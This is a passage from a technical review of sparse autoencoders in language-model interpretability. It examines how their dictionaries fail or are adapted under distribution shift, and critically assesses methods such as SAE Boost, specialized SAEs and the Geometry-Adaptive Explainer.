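An SAE could fail on a new combination because its atoms point in the wrong directions, or because its encoder computes the wrong coefficients for good atoms. The three-feature example shows that the encoder can fail even with a perfect dictionary. To get z₁ right on the training combinations, a ReLU encoder has to compute max(0, x₁), which gives 0.2 for the new activation instead of 0.8. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in a similar demonstration, with three features in two dimensions, that even an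 SAE trained with the true strengths as targets failed on the combination missing from training.

The larger experiments use 50 to 10,000 features. The first feature appears only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the shifted test data. A classifier again predicts from the inferred code whether the first feature's strength is above 0.5.

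To separate the two faults, they replaced the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that solves the sparse coding problem afresh for each activation. Leaving out a momentum term that speeds it up, FISTA repeats the step

z ← S(z − ηDᵀ(Dz − x))

where η is a step size. The part in brackets changes the code to reduce the reconstruction error, and S moves every coefficient towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero. A coefficient can switch off and come back on in later steps. FISTA has no trained parts, so it can't become attached to the combinations in the training data, but it does depend on the dictionary.

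| Dictionary | Source of the code | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The true one | FISTA | About 97% accuracy at every size |
| Learned by alternating with FISTA | FISTA | 92% with up to 500 features, against 83% for a linear classifier on raw activations; behind that classifier at larger sizes |
| The SAE's | FISTA | No meaningful improvement over the SAE's encoder |
| The SAE's | The SAE's encoder | No consistent advantage over raw activations |

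The first row shows that the task is solvable and that the true dictionary works unchanged on new combinations. The third row shows that a better encoder can't make up for errors in the SAE's atoms. The average cosine similarity between learned and true atoms ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 depending on the type of SAE, so some dictionaries were far from the true one.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck, although they blame the encoder instead in parts of the paper. Both are at fault. ReLU encoders and a closely related type activated about 90% of all features, and only about a tenth of the features they activated were present. Fixing the dictionary is necessary, but a one-step encoder might still fail with the right dictionary, as it does in the small example. Training standard encoders on the true dictionary at each size would show how much of the loss the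 encoders cause.

More data helped the dictionary learned with FISTA but not the SAEs. With 100 features, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, the correlation between inferred and true strengths rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 examples. With 10,000 features, the correlation was only about 0.3 on new combinations and nearly as low on familiar ones, so at that size the dictionary was wrong even without a distribution shift.

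In another artificial test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction on the training distribution is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the features that later inputs will combine in new ways.

It's less clear how much of this applies to language models. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues' method averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for raw activations and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. This shows that the method works with 16,384 atoms, but the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts. No public benchmark holds out combinations of concepts in natural text.

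DeepMind's near-perfect result with raw activations also suggests that some important shifts don't cause this kind of interference. Gemma may represent harmful intent strongly enough that other features rarely cancel it.

### When a sparse rule should carry over

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a theorem about when a rule learned on one distribution works on another. Each input has n features. The correct rule f and the learned rule h each depend on at most k of them, and A is the set of features that at least one of the two rules uses. Suppose the number of training examples is at least

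C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

where C is a constant and d measures how flexible the rules on k features are. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits all the training examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. This holds for any new distribution in which the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features can change arbitrarily.

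The bound holds because whether f and h disagree on an input depends only on the features in A. Disagreements are therefore as common in the new data as in the old, where standard learning theory limits how often they occur. The k log n term appears because the features that matter are not known in advance.

A rule that fits the training data can fail on new data even if the features in f keep their distribution. Suppose the right answer is x₁, and x₂ is 0 throughout training. The rule "x₁, but reversed if x₂ is 1" fits the training data perfectly but is always wrong on new data where x₂ is always 1.

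A second version of the theorem allows the distribution on A to change, as long as events that are common in the new data were not too rare in training. If every event with probability at least ε in the new data had at least r times that probability in training, roughly 1/r times as many examples are enough.

This explains several of the results above. In the compositional experiments, the correct rule depends only on the first feature's strength, so a classifier that uses only the true strength is unaffected by the other features. In the three-feature example, the linear classifier on activations uses x₁, which equals z₁ − z₃, so it depends on two features. Their joint distribution changes because they never occurred together in training. Similarly, translation into French changes the distribution of the "living room" atom, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a classifier that uses it.

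The theorem requires the correct rule to be sparse in the features being used, which may not be true if the SAE's atoms mix the true features. It therefore doesn't imply that classifiers on a few SAE atoms should generalize.

Aaronson and colleagues also illustrate the idea with US census data. They trained a logistic regression on Californians to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then tested it on other Californians and on Texans. With about 100 nonzero weights, it scored 87.5% on Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700, it still scored 87.6% on Californians but only 77.3% on Texans. Too much sparsity also hurt, since the model scored 81.7% on Texans with eight weights. The features were census columns with fixed meanings, which SAE atoms may not have.

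### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A dictionary that generalizes poorly could still be useful if its codes showed when an input is unfamiliar. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this on image classifiers. They trained TopK SAEs on several layers using ImageNet and stored the average code μ_c of each class c at each layer. For a new image, they take the class ĉ that the classifier predicts and compute

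score = average over layers of cos(z, μ_ĉ)

A low score means that the image's code doesn't resemble the usual code for its predicted class.

Across eight datasets with subjects outside ImageNet's classes, the method averaged an AUC of 0.924 on a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven existing methods. On ResNet-50, an older kind of network, it led by only 0.896 to 0.893. The method also had the best average AUC for familiar subjects in an unfamiliar form, such as corrupted photographs and art.

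The averages combine very different results across datasets. On the vision transformer, the AUC was 0.986 for handwritten digits, which look nothing like ImageNet images, but 0.726 for SSB-Hard, whose images resemble ImageNet's. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts 84% of SSB-Hard images.

Some of the lead probably comes from using several layers rather than from the SAEs. When Karmacharya and colleagues gave a nearest-neighbour method the same extra layers, it improved more than their own method did. They report these improvements but not the resulting scores, so it's unclear how much of the lead would remain if both methods used the same layers.

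The score compares only codes, so it can't show whether the directions in the network have moved. Another test in the same paper gives some information about meaning, using GPT-5.5 to judge whether the descriptions of the most active atoms fitted each image. They fitted familiar images more often than shifted ones, especially in later layers. Atom labels are therefore less reliable on the unfamiliar inputs that people would most want explained.

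Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026, *At the Edge of Understanding*) trained a small GPT-2 on children's stories without typos, and an SAE on its activations. When every word in a text contained a typo, the number of different atoms active over the text rose by nearly 30%. They used an ordinary sparsity penalty instead of TopK so that this number could vary.

Some of the extra atoms labeled spurious may accurately describe the input. Typos create letter sequences that clean stories lack, so text with typos could reasonably need more atoms.

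Their detection score combines this effect with the reconstruction error:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖²/s + Σ_i z_i log((1 − p_i)/p_i)

where s is the median error in training and p_i is how often atom i was active there. An atom that was active half the time adds nothing, while one that was active once in a thousand tokens adds 6.9 times its coefficient. The score can therefore respond both to activations that the dictionary describes badly and to ones that it describes well with rare atoms.

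*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that the representations of Llama models become sparser as reasoning tasks move further from the training distribution. This may be compatible with the finding that unfamiliar text activates more features, because the two results concern different kinds of shift, and a vector can have few large entries in one set of coordinates and many in another. But unfamiliar text may not always activate more features. An alarm based only on a high count of active atoms could miss a shift that lowers the count, so it would need testing on the kinds of shift people expect.

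## Retraining or extending a dictionary for a new domain

When a dictionary describes inputs from a new domain poorly, the simplest remedy is to fine-tune it by continuing its training on text from that domain. A dictionary trained on general text can have gaps because SAEs mostly learn features that occur often. In the artificial tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, most designs recovered only a few of the true features, and nearly all of those were among the most frequent. A concept that is common in chemistry journals but rare on web pages may therefore have no atom.

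Fine-tuning can also change atoms that already worked, so earlier interpretations of them may no longer hold. Some alternatives avoid this, while others mainly involve finding better training data.

### A second SAE for the errors

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, freeze the original SAE and train a second, smaller one on what it misses. If the original reconstructs an activation x as x̂, their method, SAE Boost, computes

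e = x − x̂  (the first SAE's error)

ê = D_r σ(W_r x + c_r)  (the second SAE's estimate of it)

where σ keeps only the strongest coefficients. Training on domain text minimises ‖e − ê‖² plus a sparsity penalty, and the final reconstruction is x̂ + ê. The second SAE has no constant offset in its decoder, so it adds nothing when none of its atoms is active.

For example, an SAE that learned only the prose atoms d₁ and d₂ of the four-atom dictionary reconstructs the activation 3d₁ + 2d₃ + 5d₄ from a commented program as 3d₁, leaving the error 2d₃ + 5d₄. If the second SAE has learned d₄, it adds 5d₄, which raises the reconstructed share of the activation's squared length from 9/38 (24%) to 34/38 (89%). On the prose activation 3d₁ + d₂, the new atom stays inactive and the reconstruction doesn't change.

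The method also repairs the reconstruction when a direction has moved, but the new atom is harder to interpret. Suppose the model represents negation along d₁ in prose but along 0.87d₁ + 0.5d₃, 30 degrees away, in legal text. In legal text, negation at strength 4 then gives the activation 3.46d₁ + 2d₃. The old SAE returns 3.46d₁, and the second SAE learns d₃ to supply the remaining 2d₃. The sum is exact, but negation now takes two atoms, and d₃ is only a correction to the old direction.

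Koriagin and colleagues tested the method on a late layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. They trained the original SAE on educational web pages, with about 50 active atoms per token. They trained each second SAE on a billion tokens from one domain, with 1,024 atoms, about five of them active per token. The table gives the explained variance, with the average number of active atoms in brackets. For general text, the ranges cover the three adapted versions.

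| Method | General text | UN debates | Chemistry | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.719 (50) | 0.693 (56) | 0.571 (47) | 0.455 (57) |
| SAE Boost | 0.717–0.719 (50–51) | 0.774 (61) | 0.716 (52) | 0.725 (62) |
| New atoms in the original SAE | 0.708–0.716 (52) | 0.774 (64) | 0.726 (56) | 0.741 (71) |
| Stitching | 0.702–0.719 (50) | 0.703 (57) | 0.590 (49) | 0.505 (60) |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.448–0.517 (66–95) | 0.850 (50) | 0.837 (50) | 0.829 (50) |

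Five more atoms per token are enough to describe each domain about as well as general text. The gain is largest where the original SAE was worst. In Japanese, for instance, explained variance doubled from 0.348 to 0.695. When Koriagin and colleagues replaced Qwen's activations on Russian text with the reconstructions, the model's loss was 4.72 with the original SAE and 2.06 with SAE Boost. They don't report the loss with the real activations, so it's unclear how much the SAE Boost reconstructions still raise it. For a public Llama-3.1-8B SAE, explained variance on Russian improved only from 0.657 to 0.713.

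The most informative comparison is with adding new atoms to the original SAE, because the two methods are nearly the same. Since e − ê = x − (x̂ + ê), learning the error is equivalent to adding atoms to the frozen SAE and training only those atoms to reconstruct x. The main remaining difference is probably the sparsity rule, because SAE Boost gives the new atoms a small budget of their own. This fits the results, where SAE Boost uses fewer atoms but explains slightly less variance on chemistry and Russian. With ten active atoms instead of five, it reached 0.781 on the UN debates with 66 atoms in total, slightly above the extended SAE's 0.774 with 64.

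Stitching fine-tunes a copy of the SAE and moves the 1,024 atoms that changed most back into the original. It probably performs poorly because those atoms were tuned to work with others that had also changed.

Full fine-tuning describes the new domain much better than the other methods do, but it ruins the dictionary for general text. This matters only if one dictionary has to serve both, since we can otherwise keep the original for general text. In the notation x ≈ b_s + D_s z, fine-tuning gives each domain its own D_s, so we need a way to choose s.

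In SAE Boost, that choice depends on a fixed threshold for each new atom, learned in training, which the atom's coefficient must exceed. These thresholds keep the new atoms almost entirely inactive on general text but are less effective on text from other specialized domains. Russian text activated 62 atoms per token with only the Russian addition and 66 when the chemistry and UN additions were also in use, while explained variance fell from 0.725 to 0.714. About four atoms from the wrong domains were therefore active on a typical Russian token. The loss is small with three additions but could grow as more are added.

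The second SAE also needs more text than many specialised domains have. With fewer than 100 million training tokens, its poorly trained atoms lowered the explained variance on general text by up to 31%. This loss became negligible after about 200 million tokens.

Koriagin and colleagues cite the new atoms' low cosine similarity to the old ones as evidence that they capture new information. Some of this dissimilarity comes from the method. If the first SAE's coefficients are the best ones for its active atoms, its reconstruction error is perpendicular to all of those atoms, whether the domain has new concepts or old ones in new directions. The atoms' descriptions are better evidence. One new atom tracks oxygen in chemical contexts, while its three closest old atoms track numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. Descriptions of the new atoms also predicted their activity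 better, scoring 0.75 on average compared with 0.67 for the old atoms, although the researchers tested the new atoms on chemistry and the old ones on web text.

### Finding rare text and giving it more weight

Specialized SAEs need much less domain text to start with. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) began with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and searched a large web collection for similar passages. They then fine-tuned a general SAE for Gemma-2B on the 13.9 million tokens they found.

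An SAE trained on passages found by shared words generalized reasonably well to other physics papers but poorly to physics questions written as instructions. Dense retrieval, which compares vectors representing the passages' meaning, gave better results on both. Training repeatedly on the small seed set helped on papers but hurt on instructions, probably because the SAE had adapted to the papers' format. A specialised dictionary can therefore also perform poorly under distribution shift.

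Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so even within physics it favours common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues also tried tilted risk minimization, which replaces the average over a batch of N activations with losses L₁, …, L_N by

L̃(t) = (1/t) log( (1/N) Σ exp(t L_i) )

The gradient of L̃ is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual losses, with weights

w_i = exp(t L_i) / Σ_j exp(t L_j)

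For two activations with losses of 1 and 3:

| Tilt t | Tilted loss | Weight on the loss of 1 | Weight on the loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 2.86 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

As the tilt t grows, the tilted loss approaches the larger of the two losses. Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and a billion. Even at 500, a loss of 3.00 gets over 99% of the weight against a loss of 2.99, so in most batches training responds almost entirely to the activation with the highest loss.

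However, an activation can have the largest loss because it is unusually long, not because it contains a rare concept. Squared error grows with length, so this can happen even if the SAE captures most of the activation. Dividing each squared error by the activation's squared length would be a simple way to check whether this matters.

In the physics experiment, the tilted SAEs had atoms that promoted more of the rare words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions of these atoms also predicted their activity better than its descriptions of atoms in an SAE fine-tuned on general web text. Specialised SAEs without the tilt showed no such gain. With 85 to 100 active atoms, the tilted SAEs preserved the language model's predictions about as well as the untilted ones, but they did worse outside that range.

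The main practical test used specialised SAEs trained without the tilt. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the job perfectly. They deleted the atoms most responsible for the gender signal and tested the classifier on all four combinations of gender and job. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with general SAEs and to 88.5% with specialised ones. The specialised SAEs had trained on 8 million tokens found using only five biographies.

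Retraining the classifier after the deletion nearly removed the difference, with 89.0% for the general SAEs and 89.5% for the specialised ones. The comparison also lacks a general SAE fine-tuned for equally long on random text, which would show how much of the gain came from the choice of passages. The gain was larger for dictionaries with an eighth as many atoms, where fine-tuning on the selected text raised worst-group accuracy from 48.6% to 78.8%, slightly above the full-sized general SAEs.

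### Training on the model's own text

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) address a different mismatch, where the SAE's training text is unfamiliar to the language model itself. They prompt the model with only a beginning-of-sequence token and train an SAE on 100 to 150 million tokens of the text it generates.

Stability here is the share of an SAE's atoms that have a close match in a second SAE trained the same way from a different random seed. In Pythia-2.8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, 29% of atoms matched when the SAEs were trained on text the model had generated, and 13 to 22% when they were trained on collections of instructions. Two collections of ordinary web text usually gave higher stability than the model's own text, the Pile in all five models tested and FineWeb in four.

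Classifiers on the new SAEs were the most accurate in 12 of 18 comparisons. Cho and colleagues also counted "fake features", atoms active on more than a tenth of random token sequences, and found fewer of them in five of seven models.

Training an SAE on text the model generates without a prompt is a good way to avoid outside data, but it doesn't prepare the SAE for a new domain. An unprompted model will seldom write about chemistry in Russian, even if it can read such text. In Gemma 2B, the opening words of the samples covered only 0.4% of the vocabulary. Starting each sample with a few words from the domain might help, but Cho and colleagues tested only unprompted text.

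### What happens to the labels

Another option is to train a new dictionary for each domain. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On Gemma-2 models, these SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than general SAEs of the same size, and had atoms for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. Some of the gain may come from the uniform question format, which leaves fewer features to learn, so clinical notes would be a useful further test. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) includes a similar test for medical search, in which an SAE was trained on one collection and evaluated on five others.

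Every atom in a retrained dictionary needs a new label. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of the same web text and matched their atoms one-to-one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, 2% of atoms matched closely after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE. With as much data as O'Neill and colleagues used, most atoms might therefore have no close match in a longer run, even if the domain stayed the same.

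Fine-tuning starts from the old atoms, so it should preserve more of them than retraining from scratch, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that it has. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the language model changes instead of the inputs. They trained models for five generations, each on text written by the previous generation, and trained control models on real text for just as long. The original SAE fitted the models trained on generated text progressively worse than the controls, and fine-tuning the SAE removed most of that gap.

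In Pythia-160M, however, classifiers that used only the best one to five atoms stayed worse than in the controls, while those that used the whole code did about as well as in the controls. The information was still there but had spread over more atoms. Gemma-2-2B showed no lasting loss of this kind.

Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen using the same algebra that makes a factor analyzer's loadings arbitrary. Rotating the atoms of a linear autoencoder changes the coefficients but not the reconstruction. In an SAE, the sparsity rule excludes most rotations because they would activate more atoms. The argument therefore shows that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee the labels are still correct, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning usually scrambles them.

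Muhamed and colleagues' data suggest that atoms' labels may become inaccurate after fine-tuning. They compared how often the same atom was active on physics text in a specialised SAE and in one fine-tuned on general text. Many atoms hardly changed, but others were active much more or less often, especially with a large tilt. A direct test would measure how well descriptions written before fine-tuning predict the same atoms' activity afterwards, on both old and new text.

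| Remedy | Text it used | Old atoms | What decides when to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Boost | A billion domain tokens | Unchanged | The new atoms' thresholds |
| Full fine-tuning | A billion domain tokens in the same comparison | All can change | A person or a separate classifier |
| Specialized SAE | A small seed set and 5 to 14 million retrieved tokens | All can change | A person or a separate classifier |
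| New medical dictionary | About 50 million domain tokens | Replaced | A person or a separate classifier |
| FaithfulSAE | 100 to 150 million generated tokens | Replaced | One dictionary for all inputs |

SAE Boost is the safest choice for someone who has already labelled a dictionary, because every old atom keeps its direction and its coefficient on every input. The labels can still be wrong in the new domain, like the "living rooms" label that failed on French. SAE Boost, fine-tuning and specialised dictionaries all require someone to notice the new domain and collect text from it first, so none of them provides new atoms for a shift that nobody expected.

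A compromise that requires less training is to keep the encoder and fine-tune only the decoder. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) does this with a small set of prompts from the new domain, to keep the features stable. The same atoms are then active on the same inputs as before, but their directions can change. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the atoms' meanings and effects depend on these directions, so they can change even when the coefficients don't. It also compares several retraining methods directly.

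## The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, which realigns a dictionary with new data

Lim and colleagues' Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE) keeps the encoder of an existing SAE or transcoder and computes a new decoder from about 2,000 activations on the new text. This takes seconds and uses no gradient descent. They theorize that dictionaries become less faithful on new inputs, matching the model's actual computation less well, because these inputs rotate the subspace that activations mostly occupy while the dictionary still points along the old one.

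GAE outperformed nearly all the retrained dictionaries in the comparison. The theory is less convincing, because aligning the two subspaces exactly made the dictionary worse.

### Measuring the gap

The theory describes a dataset by its second-moment matrix,

M = E[xxᵀ]

where x is an activation or, for a transcoder, the MLP output it has to predict. For a unit vector u, the number uᵀMu is the average squared length of the activations along u. The r eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues therefore span the active subspace. Let P_old and P_new be the projectors onto the active subspaces of the original training data and the new data.

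The dictionary D also gets an r-dimensional subspace, the explainer subspace, spanned by its first r left singular vectors. These are the directions along which the atoms have the most total squared length. If P_D projects onto this subspace, the faithfulness gap is

Δ = ‖P_new − P_D‖

This is the same distance between projectors as in the four-atom example. It equals √(2(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_r)), where θ₁, …, θ_r are the angles between the two subspaces, so it can't exceed √(2r).

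M is computed without subtracting the average activation, so a change in the average alone can create a gap, even though adjusting the decoder's constant offset b would fix the reconstruction.

### Two bounds

The first proposition is about a dictionary whose explainer subspace equals the old active subspace. Let γ_old be the difference between the r-th and (r+1)-th eigenvalues of M_old. Then

Δ ≤ (2/γ_old) ‖M_new − M_old‖

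If γ_old is small, a slight change in the data can swap the r-th direction for the next one, so the bound is weak. Lim and colleagues give this bound with √2 in place of 2, which is too small a constant. For example, if M changes from diag(4, 1) to diag(2.4, 2.6) and r = 1, the gap is 1.41, but the √2 version of the bound is 1.07.

The second proposition gives the cost of a gap. Suppose we replace each activation with its projection onto a subspace. The average squared error, or projection loss, is

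L(P) = E‖x − Px‖²

and P_new makes it as small as possible. If M_new has eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, and γ_new = λ_r − λ_(r+1), then

(γ_new/2) Δ² ≤ L(P_D) − L(P_new) ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) Δ²

The bounds hold because the explainer subspace misses a total of Δ²/2 of the top r directions and covers the same amount of the other directions instead. Each unit exchanged in this way increases the reconstruction error by at least γ_new and at most λ₁ − λ_d. Gupte and colleagues derive the same bounds for a fixed dictionary and a changing model, using a linear autoencoder as a simplified stand-in for an SAE.

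Take M_old = diag(4, 1) with r = 1, and suppose the new data are the old data rotated by 30 degrees. The active direction turns from (1, 0) to (0.87, 0.5), and the new matrix is

M_new = [3.25 1.30; 1.30 1.75]

The gap is √2 × sin 30°, or 0.707. Projecting the new data onto their own active direction loses the smaller eigenvalue, which is 1. Projecting them onto the old direction loses the average square of the second coordinate, which is 1.75, so the excess is 0.75. Both bounds in the second proposition equal (3/2) × 0.5 = 0.75. They coincide because, with only two eigenvalues, γ_new equals λ₁ − λ_d. The two matrices are 2.12 apart, so the first proposition limits the gap to 1.41, twice its actual size.

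Lim and colleagues also tested the theory on a small artificial network by gradually rotating and rescaling the covariance of its inputs. The gap and an unadapted SAE's reconstruction error rose together, while GAE kept the gap near zero and the error nearly flat. The theory predicts this, but a growing shift could raise both the gap and the error without one causing the other.

### Rotating and refitting the decoder

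GAE starts by moving the atoms into the new active subspace. Let the columns of U_D be the dictionary's first r left singular vectors, and those of U_new the first r eigenvectors of M_new. The rotated dictionary is

D_rot = U_new T U_Dᵀ D

The product U_Dᵀ D describes each atom by r coordinates, the r-by-r orthogonal matrix T rotates them, and U_new places the result in the new subspace. Any T makes the gap zero (apart from the error in estimating the subspace from a sample), so GAE picks the one that keeps D_rot closest to D. This is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and its solution comes from a singular value decomposition:

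U_Dᵀ D Dᵀ U_new = AΣBᵀ, then T = BAᵀ

The next step refits the atoms to the new activations. Because the encoder is frozen, the code z_i of each new activation x_i is already known, and finding a decoder is a regression problem. GAE minimises

average ‖x_i − Dz_i − b‖² + λ_g ‖(I − P_new)D‖² + λ_p ‖D − D_rot‖²

The λ_g term penalises atoms for leaving the new active subspace, and the λ_p term penalises them for moving away from their rotated versions. The solution is

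D_fit = P_new C B⁻¹ + (I − P_new) C (B + λ_g I)⁻¹

where B = Cov(z, z) + λ_p I and C = Cov(x, z) + λ_p D_rot. The new offset b is the average activation minus D_fit times the average code.

The formula is simplest for an atom whose coefficient has variance v and is uncorrelated with the others. Inside the active subspace, the atom's new direction is a weighted average of the regression solution, with weight v/(v + λ_p), and the rotated atom, with weight λ_p/(v + λ_p). An atom that never fires on the sample has v = 0, so it keeps the direction the rotation gave it.

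Finally, GAE can blend the two versions to limit overfitting:

D_GAE = α D_rot + (1 − α) D_fit

Lim and colleagues tried only α = 0 and α = 1, so every reported result uses either the refitted decoder or the rotation alone. All the GPT-2 SAE results and one of the three Pythia SAE results use the rotation alone.

### Three measures of faithfulness

The tests replace the activation at the last token with the dictionary's reconstruction and record the target token's logit, the model's score for that token before it converts scores into probabilities. Let ℓ be the logit with the full reconstruction, ℓ₋ₘ the logit after removing the m most important features, and ℓ₀ the logit after removing all of them. Normalised comprehensiveness (nComp) is

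nComp = (ℓ − ℓ₋₃₂) / |ℓ − ℓ₀|

A second measure, nAOPC, averages the same ratio over m = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. Higher is supposed to be better for both. The third measure, |ΔCE|, is the size of the change in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, so lower is better.

Only |ΔCE| involves the unmodified model. The other two metrics compare a reconstruction with edited versions of itself, so a dictionary could score well on them even if its reconstructions are wrong.

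Values of nComp above 1 are also hard to interpret. If the logit is 10 with all the features, 5 with none and 2 without the top 32, nComp is 8/5 = 1.6. Here the remaining features lower the logit from 5 to 2, and it isn't obvious why that counts as more faithful than a score of 1. When Lim and colleagues varied the number of activations used to fit GAE, the setting with the highest nComp also had the worst |ΔCE|.

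### Comparison with retrained dictionaries

Lim and colleagues trained transcoders and TopK SAEs on one layer each of GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, with 32 atoms per dimension. The new text came from FineWeb (web pages collected after the models' training data), Edgar (financial filings) and HaluEval (prompts meant to elicit hallucinations). They compared GAE with the unadapted dictionary, one trained on the old data with a tilted loss, and four kinds of further training. The nComp scores on 1,000 test prompts per setting were:

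| Dictionary | New text | Unadapted | Tilted | Fine-tuned | Retrained | SAE Boost | FaithfulSAE | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | FineWeb | 1.017 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 1.118 | 1.476 | 1.186 | 1.494 |
| | Edgar | 1.025 | 0.999 | 1.117 | 1.034 | 1.542 | 1.134 | 1.618 |
| | HaluEval | 0.737 | 0.732 | 0.579 | 0.528 | 0.921 | 0.740 | 0.963 |
| Pythia transcoder | FineWeb | 1.091 | 1.043 | 1.249 | 1.315 | 1.296 | 1.056 | 1.354 |
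| | Edgar | 0.828 | 0.981 | 0.860 | 0.821 | 1.297 | 0.822 | 1.652 |
| | HaluEval | 1.021 | 1.104 | 1.502 | 1.393 | 1.530 | 1.171 | 1.693 |
| GPT-2 SAE | FineWeb | 0.796 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.856 | 0.786 | 0.760 | 0.871 |
| | Edgar | 0.667 | 0.682 | 0.687 | 0.797 | 0.650 | 0.683 | 0.809 |
| | HaluEval | 1.134 | 0.987 | 1.155 | 1.276 | 1.243 | 1.082 | 1.303 |
| Pythia SAE | FineWeb | 1.536 | 1.486 | 1.618 | 1.681 | 1.451 | 1.642 | 1.677 |
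| | Edgar | 1.690 | 1.787 | 1.832 | 1.848 | 1.598 | 1.769 | 1.946 |
| | HaluEval | 1.425 | 1.762 | 1.880 | 1.855 | 1.830 | 1.678 | 1.885 |

GAE was best or tied for best in 33 of the 36 comparisons. It had the highest nComp in every row but one of the twelve, where retraining from scratch was slightly higher. Retraining also had a slightly higher nAOPC for the Pythia SAE on Edgar (0.970 against 0.968), and fine-tuning had a slightly lower |ΔCE| for the Pythia transcoder on FineWeb (0.0264 against 0.0269). GAE's effect on |ΔCE| varied a lot between models. On HaluEval, |ΔCE| fell from 0.0473 to 0.0014 for the GPT-2 transcoder, but only from 0.0354 to 0.0276 for the Pythia transcoder.

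GAE is also much faster to run. One adaptation took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia. Fine-tuning on 5 million tokens took about 2 and 12 minutes, and the methods that trained on 100 million tokens took about 39 minutes and 4 hours. GAE's times exclude the search for good values of r, λ_g, λ_p and α, which Lim and colleagues repeated for each setting. Evaluating one dictionary takes about a minute, so a broad search could easily take longer than fine-tuning.

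That search also makes the comparison less fair, because it selected settings by nComp and |ΔCE| on held-out prompts, while the other methods train mainly to reconstruct activations. Some of the baselines were probably undertrained too. SAE Boost was trained on 100 million tokens here, about half of what it needed in its original tests. The GPT-2 transcoder retrained on HaluEval had a |ΔCE| of 0.276, nearly six times that of the unadapted one, so something must have gone wrong in that run.

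The main results have no error bars, and |ΔCE| looks noisy, so small leads on this measure mean little. For the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, |ΔCE| rose from 0.0014 to 0.0121 when GAE's sample doubled from 2,048 to 4,096 activations, then fell to 0.0018 when the sample doubled again.

The gains were small in the one test on a larger model, which used a public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval. nComp rose from 0.789 to 0.794 and nAOPC from 0.572 to 0.597, while |ΔCE| fell from 0.065 to 0.060. GAE still beat fine-tuning and SAE Boost, and it took about 30 seconds, compared with nearly five and a half hours for fine-tuning.

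Some of GAE's benefit is unrelated to distribution shift. On unseen text from the original training corpus, it raised nComp from 1.011 to 1.109 for the GPT-2 transcoder and from 0.746 to 0.820 for the Pythia transcoder. Lim and colleagues suggest that even this text has a slightly different second moment from the full corpus. A simpler explanation is that the original decoders could also be improved on familiar text.

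### Closing the gap can make a dictionary worse

The most informative experiment applies GAE's steps one at a time to the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, with r = 32 and a largest possible gap of 8:

| Decoder | Faithfulness gap | nComp |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| After the rotation | 0 | 0.44 |
| After the rotation and the refit | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Removing the gap lowered nComp by 40%, though it should have restored most of the lost faithfulness if the gap were the main cause. The best decoder has a gap because the refit again moved atoms partly out of the active subspace.

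In their ICML abstract, Lim and colleagues write that the gap controls how much faithfulness a dictionary loses. Their second proposition proves this for projection loss, which is a different quantity. They are more careful in the appendix, where they write that projection loss isn't equivalent to the three measures. Their bound there on changes in nComp doesn't determine whether nComp will go up or down.

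Faithfulness can also improve while the gap remains large. Fine-tuning the GPT-2 transcoder left angles of 40 to 90 degrees between its explainer subspace and the active subspace on all three kinds of text, but on Edgar it raised nComp from 1.025 to 1.117 and cut |ΔCE| from 0.0201 to 0.0047. Another comparison used the Pythia SAE on FineWeb. There, PCA on the new activations had zero gap by construction, but its |ΔCE| was 0.132, six times the unadapted SAE's 0.022.

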